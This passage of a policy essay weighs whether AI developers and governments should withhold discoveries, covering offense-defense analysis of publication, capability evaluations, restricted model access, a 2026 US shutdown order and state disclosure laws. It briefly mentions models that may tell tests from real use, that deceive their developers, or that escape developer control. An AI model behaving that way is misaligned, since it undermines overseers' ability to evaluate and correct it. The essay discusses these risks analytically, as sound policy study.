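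The obstacle is much smaller for insights that apply after the main training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements in AI increasingly come from such techniques, though larger training runs still help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams, or even individuals, could use some of them to make publicly available models more capable. The models these teams can start from also improve each year. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. Someone with such a card couldn't use a leaked plan for a giant training run, but might be able to try a leaked prompting method the same day.

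## Should AI developers withhold particular discoveries, and who should decide?

Suppose a developer discovers a prompting method that makes freely available AI models much better at hacking. Attackers could use it within hours, but defenders could also use it to find and repair flaws in their software. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine which side gains more from publication. They wrote after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, when many AI researchers were borrowing the rule from computer security that publishing a weakness helps people fix it. They argue that this rule often holds for software but that AI researchers can't assume it holds in their field.

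### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered its findings anyway or heard them from one another, or if they can't understand the paper or lack the resources to use it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A paper's insight helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves, published code helps less skilled people, and published weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

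Defenders also benefit only from knowledge that they lacked and can use. How much they benefit depends on how many people start working on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Defenders benefit more from learning about flaws in software than flaws in physical locks, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time.

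Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the case of the locks, because AI can imitate people and exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Automatic detectors may not solve this either. Researchers at the University of Washington published Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others build defences. But when they used a detector to remove the fakes it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

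They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so a finding could be worth publishing even if it helped attackers more than defenders.

The contrast with software has also weakened since 2020. AI tools now find flaws faster than maintainers repair them, as the backlog in Anthropic's ledger shows, so a better method of finding flaws could help attackers for months before defenders catch up.

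The table applies the framework to three kinds of AI discovery. The answers are rough, and a particular case could differ.

| Discovery | Who could misuse it? | Would they get it anyway? | What could defenders do with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight about large training runs | A few rich companies and states | Probably, in time | Little, unless they train large models |
| Elicitation method for open-weight models | Anyone with suitable hardware | Often, by experimenting | Test existing models, but not recall them |
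| Test result showing a dangerous capability | Nobody directly | Yes, if the model is on sale | Prepare for the threat |

The case for secrecy is strongest for an elicitation method that many people could use but few would think of. It is weaker for an insight about large training runs, since most organisations able to use it also employ people who could rediscover it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to decide. This is good advice for people who write a field's rules, but a single laboratory can't impose its answer on the others. Joliot raised the same difficulty when he turned down Szilard's pact in 1939.

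### Does secrecy buy time for safety work?

Developers may also withhold a discovery to stay ahead of their rivals. A company with a lead can pause to test and secure its models without falling behind. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as wanting strong security for "model weights and algorithmic secrets", along with export controls on chips, so that regulation at home would not let China catch up.

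A company's lead over its competitors improves safety only if the company uses the time for safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, so six weeks is between a sixth and a third of that lead. Anthropic's lead over its closest American competitors is probably shorter, so the delay may have used up a larger share of it. Another company with the same lead could use it to win customers or build a stronger model.

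### The case for sharing what models can do

Paul Christiano argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that people should publish much more about what AI models can and can't do. He had helped set up ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. He wanted it to share its test tasks, its results and its observations about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. He would accept publishing small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results.

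Christiano thinks developers who underestimate a model are likely to protect it too weakly, or to believe wrongly that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments tend to act when they see dangerous capabilities. People who work with the models every day have a good sense of their abilities, so publication mainly informs everyone else. Christiano guesses that better understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent. He makes a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

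Part of his reasoning is that faster progress now can mean slower progress later. If developers make the easy improvements to agents today, fewer will be left when AI is more dangerous. He guesses that speeding up progress by one day now gives back half a day later. He values a later day at about twice as much, because more researchers and governments will be working on the problem by then:

Net effect = −1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0 days

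Christiano considers any estimate from 0 to 0.9 days given back reasonable, so the net effect could range from a loss of 1 day to a gain of 0.8. This part of his argument is outdated because he assumed that developers were investing little in agents, which are now among their main products. He notes that speeding up a field that already receives heavy investment gives back less time, and may give back none.

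His evidence on rediscovery has held up better. He reports that people independently found chain-of-thought prompting several times within two months of OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI staff had discussed the idea before training the model. The method did not spread widely at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well. If Google had withheld its 2022 paper on the method, it would have been hiding something others had already found by experimenting.

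Christiano's argument conflicts less with Shevlane and Dafoe's than it seems to. They consider people misusing AI, while he mainly worries about AI systems taking control from people. He also wants to publish mostly measurements of what models can do, which help an attacker much less than methods would. A developer could follow both arguments by publishing its test results and withholding the techniques that produced them.

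Test results can still reveal an existence fact, as OpenAI's did when it announced its reasoning model o1. Publishing them gives away little if the model is already on sale, because rivals can test it themselves. The decision is harder when only the developer can use the model. Rivals would learn the most from those results, but so would governments, which have no other way to see what capabilities are coming. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Governments needed to know that, and the figure alone would not tell a rival how to achieve the same speed.

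### Delay, limited circulation and partial evidence

Several groups have published part of their work and withheld the rest, at least at first. In August 2023 ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Readers learned roughly what the models could do but could not repeat the tests. Christiano thought the group should eventually share considerably more. The Grover team published its code and data but at first gave the larger model's weights only to researchers who asked by email. It released the weights to everyone several months later.

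Delaying publication is useful only if somebody uses the time. A maintainer can repair a program during an embargo. A few months' warning about artificial voices might have let banks change how they identify customers, but it would not have changed how other people answer the phone. A developer that delays publication should therefore be able to say who will use the time and what would end the delay. Google's team did not do this when it withheld its quantum circuits.

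Companies can also share findings among themselves. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* describes an agreement that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They promised to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The public description does not make clear how binding the promise is, or whether it covers ways of making models safer.

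### Safety findings that stay inside companies

Secrecy about capabilities can also hide research that would make everyone's models safer. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had published most of its research on catastrophic risks. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers said that their company generally favours publication but does not publish everything.

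Companies have good reasons to hold back some safety work. Describing a successful way around a model's safeguards could help people misuse the model. Researchers may also lack time to write up a minor improvement, and the post suggests that such ordinary reasons explain most of the unpublished work. But a company might also want to be the only one with a safe product, or hide a technique to avoid criticism for deciding it is too expensive to use. The evidence for these motives is mostly anecdotal. The post's best parallel comes from self-driving cars, where interviews in 2025 found that companies guarded crash data as a competitive advantage.

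Hiding safety research has drawbacks even if the motive is innocent. Other companies may release models without a protection that already exists, and outside researchers may spend months repeating finished work. They may also neglect an important problem because they assume the big laboratories are working on it.

Some findings belong to both safety and capability research, so a rule to publish the first and withhold the second would not settle every case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the profits paid for more capable models. The post suggests that outside auditors could read a company's unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify that the company shares what matters. Such audits would not get every finding to the people who need it, but they would make it harder for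 a company to use a real danger as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

### Restricting access to a model

In 2026 AI companies increasingly restricted who could use their most capable models, instead of hiding what the models could do. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a Georgetown University research centre's note on a TIME article, gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind as examples. The concerns behind such restrictions include misuse in hacking and biology. In June, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to all users but limited Claude Mythos 5 to partners in the Glasswing programme.

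Restricted access is easier to enforce for a model than it would have been for the bird flu papers, which any recipient could have forwarded. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can let its partners use the capability for defense without giving them the method behind it. It can also record what they ask and cut off anyone who misuses the model.

The restrictions do not hide that the capability exists, since the company has to tell partners why they should apply. They also can't stop a rival from developing the same capability within months. If the rival publishes its weights, it loses control of them too, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. An approved partner might also misuse its access or let somebody steal its password.

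Restricted access therefore works as a delay. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from attackers may divert money and attention from repairing the systems those attackers would target, and that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. A hospital that is not a partner has to wait for protection, and an independent researcher without access can't check the company's account of the danger.

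### Leaving the decision to companies

A company knows more than anyone else about its own discoveries, but it also profits from some secrets and may suffer from disclosing others. Even well-meaning companies can disagree. Suppose that ten laboratories have made the same dangerous discovery and that each independently has a 10 percent chance of deciding to publish it. The numbers are invented, but they show how fragile separate decisions are:

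P(at least one publishes) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If one of ten laboratories is willing to publish a finding, it decides for all of them, even if the other nine are right to keep quiet. Amodei makes a similar point about safety in general. In the essay that Stanton reports, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

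### The US government's framework and the June shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that directs agencies to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, and to help the government choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Because the threshold is based on hacking ability, a model that was dangerous only in biology would apparently not be covered.

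Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, says in its court filing *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

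The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The policy institute CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt people using the models to defend computer systems. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to the government's request, made without any public order, to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners.

The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he also argues that the United States has no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use this power. According to Tech Policy Press, export rules were built for transferring an identifiable item, while a model is a service that people can use from anywhere at any time. Congress defined Restricted Data in a statute, so nuclear scientists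 could read what it covered, but AI developers had no comparable definition of a model too dangerous for foreigners to use.

The June order also shows the limits of controlling access. It took two models away from their users, but it could not remove people's knowledge of what the models had done.

### When the rules are secret too

The government completed its voluntary framework at the end of July but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that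 on 30 October the government said it would release none of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. They include the seven-page framework, a draft order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worried the agency most. Thieves could use a public list of partners to choose whose accounts to steal. The government also says the names come from companies' confidential customer lists.

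The case for hiding the framework itself is weaker. The government says releasing it could gravely damage national security, but the executive order classifies only the testing process, and the government has shown the framework to private companies. Rules about deadlines, confidentiality and choosing partners would not teach anyone to hack. Officials could remove any passage that would, although they say they found nothing they could reasonably separate and release.

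Outsiders who can't see the rules can't check whether officials apply them consistently or favour particular companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones and that open-source developers were largely left out. Protect Democracy points out that California's legislators were working on AI standards without being able to see the federal ones. A smaller developer who doesn't know the rules may also avoid permitted work, just as an inventor might if they couldn't find out what attracts a secrecy order.

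### Telling a regulator without telling the public

State laws take a different approach, combining public rules with some confidential reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

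New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a news site about payments, reported in November 2026 that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Neither reporting duty is designed to reveal a secret discovery. Under SB 53, incidents are events such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it, or deceiving its developer in a way that seriously increases the risk of catastrophe. A discovery that makes models much more capable is not an incident. A developer might have to mention the resulting danger in its risk assessments, but it could keep the discovery itself secret for years.

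Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 would go further. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. They would share the most sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators. Evaluators working inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. The government or testers it licensed would examine every frontier model, and the government could block dangerous releases and even internal training.

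| Arrangement | What the government or evaluators get | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Federal framework | Voluntary early access to models | The executive order, but not the framework |
| SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Safety frameworks with redactions, annual summaries |
| RAISE Act | Incident reports | Safety frameworks |
| Amodei's proposals | Sensitive incident details, mandatory tests, access inside companies | Disclosure of serious incidents, without the most sensitive details |

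Embedded evaluators could tell the public that a capability is dangerous without explaining how a company produced it. They could also notice if a company was using a claim of secrecy to hide a safety problem. Each evaluator could leak the secret, but the added risk can be small. Under Quist's rule that the risk grows with the number of people who know, telling 25 evaluators about an insight that 500 employees already share would make a deliberate betrayal about 5 percent more likely. A regulator that collected every company's secrets on one computer network would be a much bigger risk.

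Amodei's company, Anthropic, would benefit from stronger protection for its algorithmic secrets and from rules that slowed its competitors as much as itself. Its conduct supports his claim that voluntary restraint is not enough. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which he says it may lengthen over time. Anthropic has also let METR assess its models and safety practices since October, which gives outsiders some way to check its claims before any law requires it.

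Amodei wants any government power to block a model to follow a clear administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The public could see no such process behind the June order against his own company. Courts might also limit this power. Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. A paper that explains an algorithmic insight is much more clearly speech, and the *Progressive* case did not settle whether the government may stop a private citizen from publishing even nuclear secrets. Officials would therefore probably find it easier to stop a company from releasing a model than to stop one of its former researchers from publishing the idea behind it.
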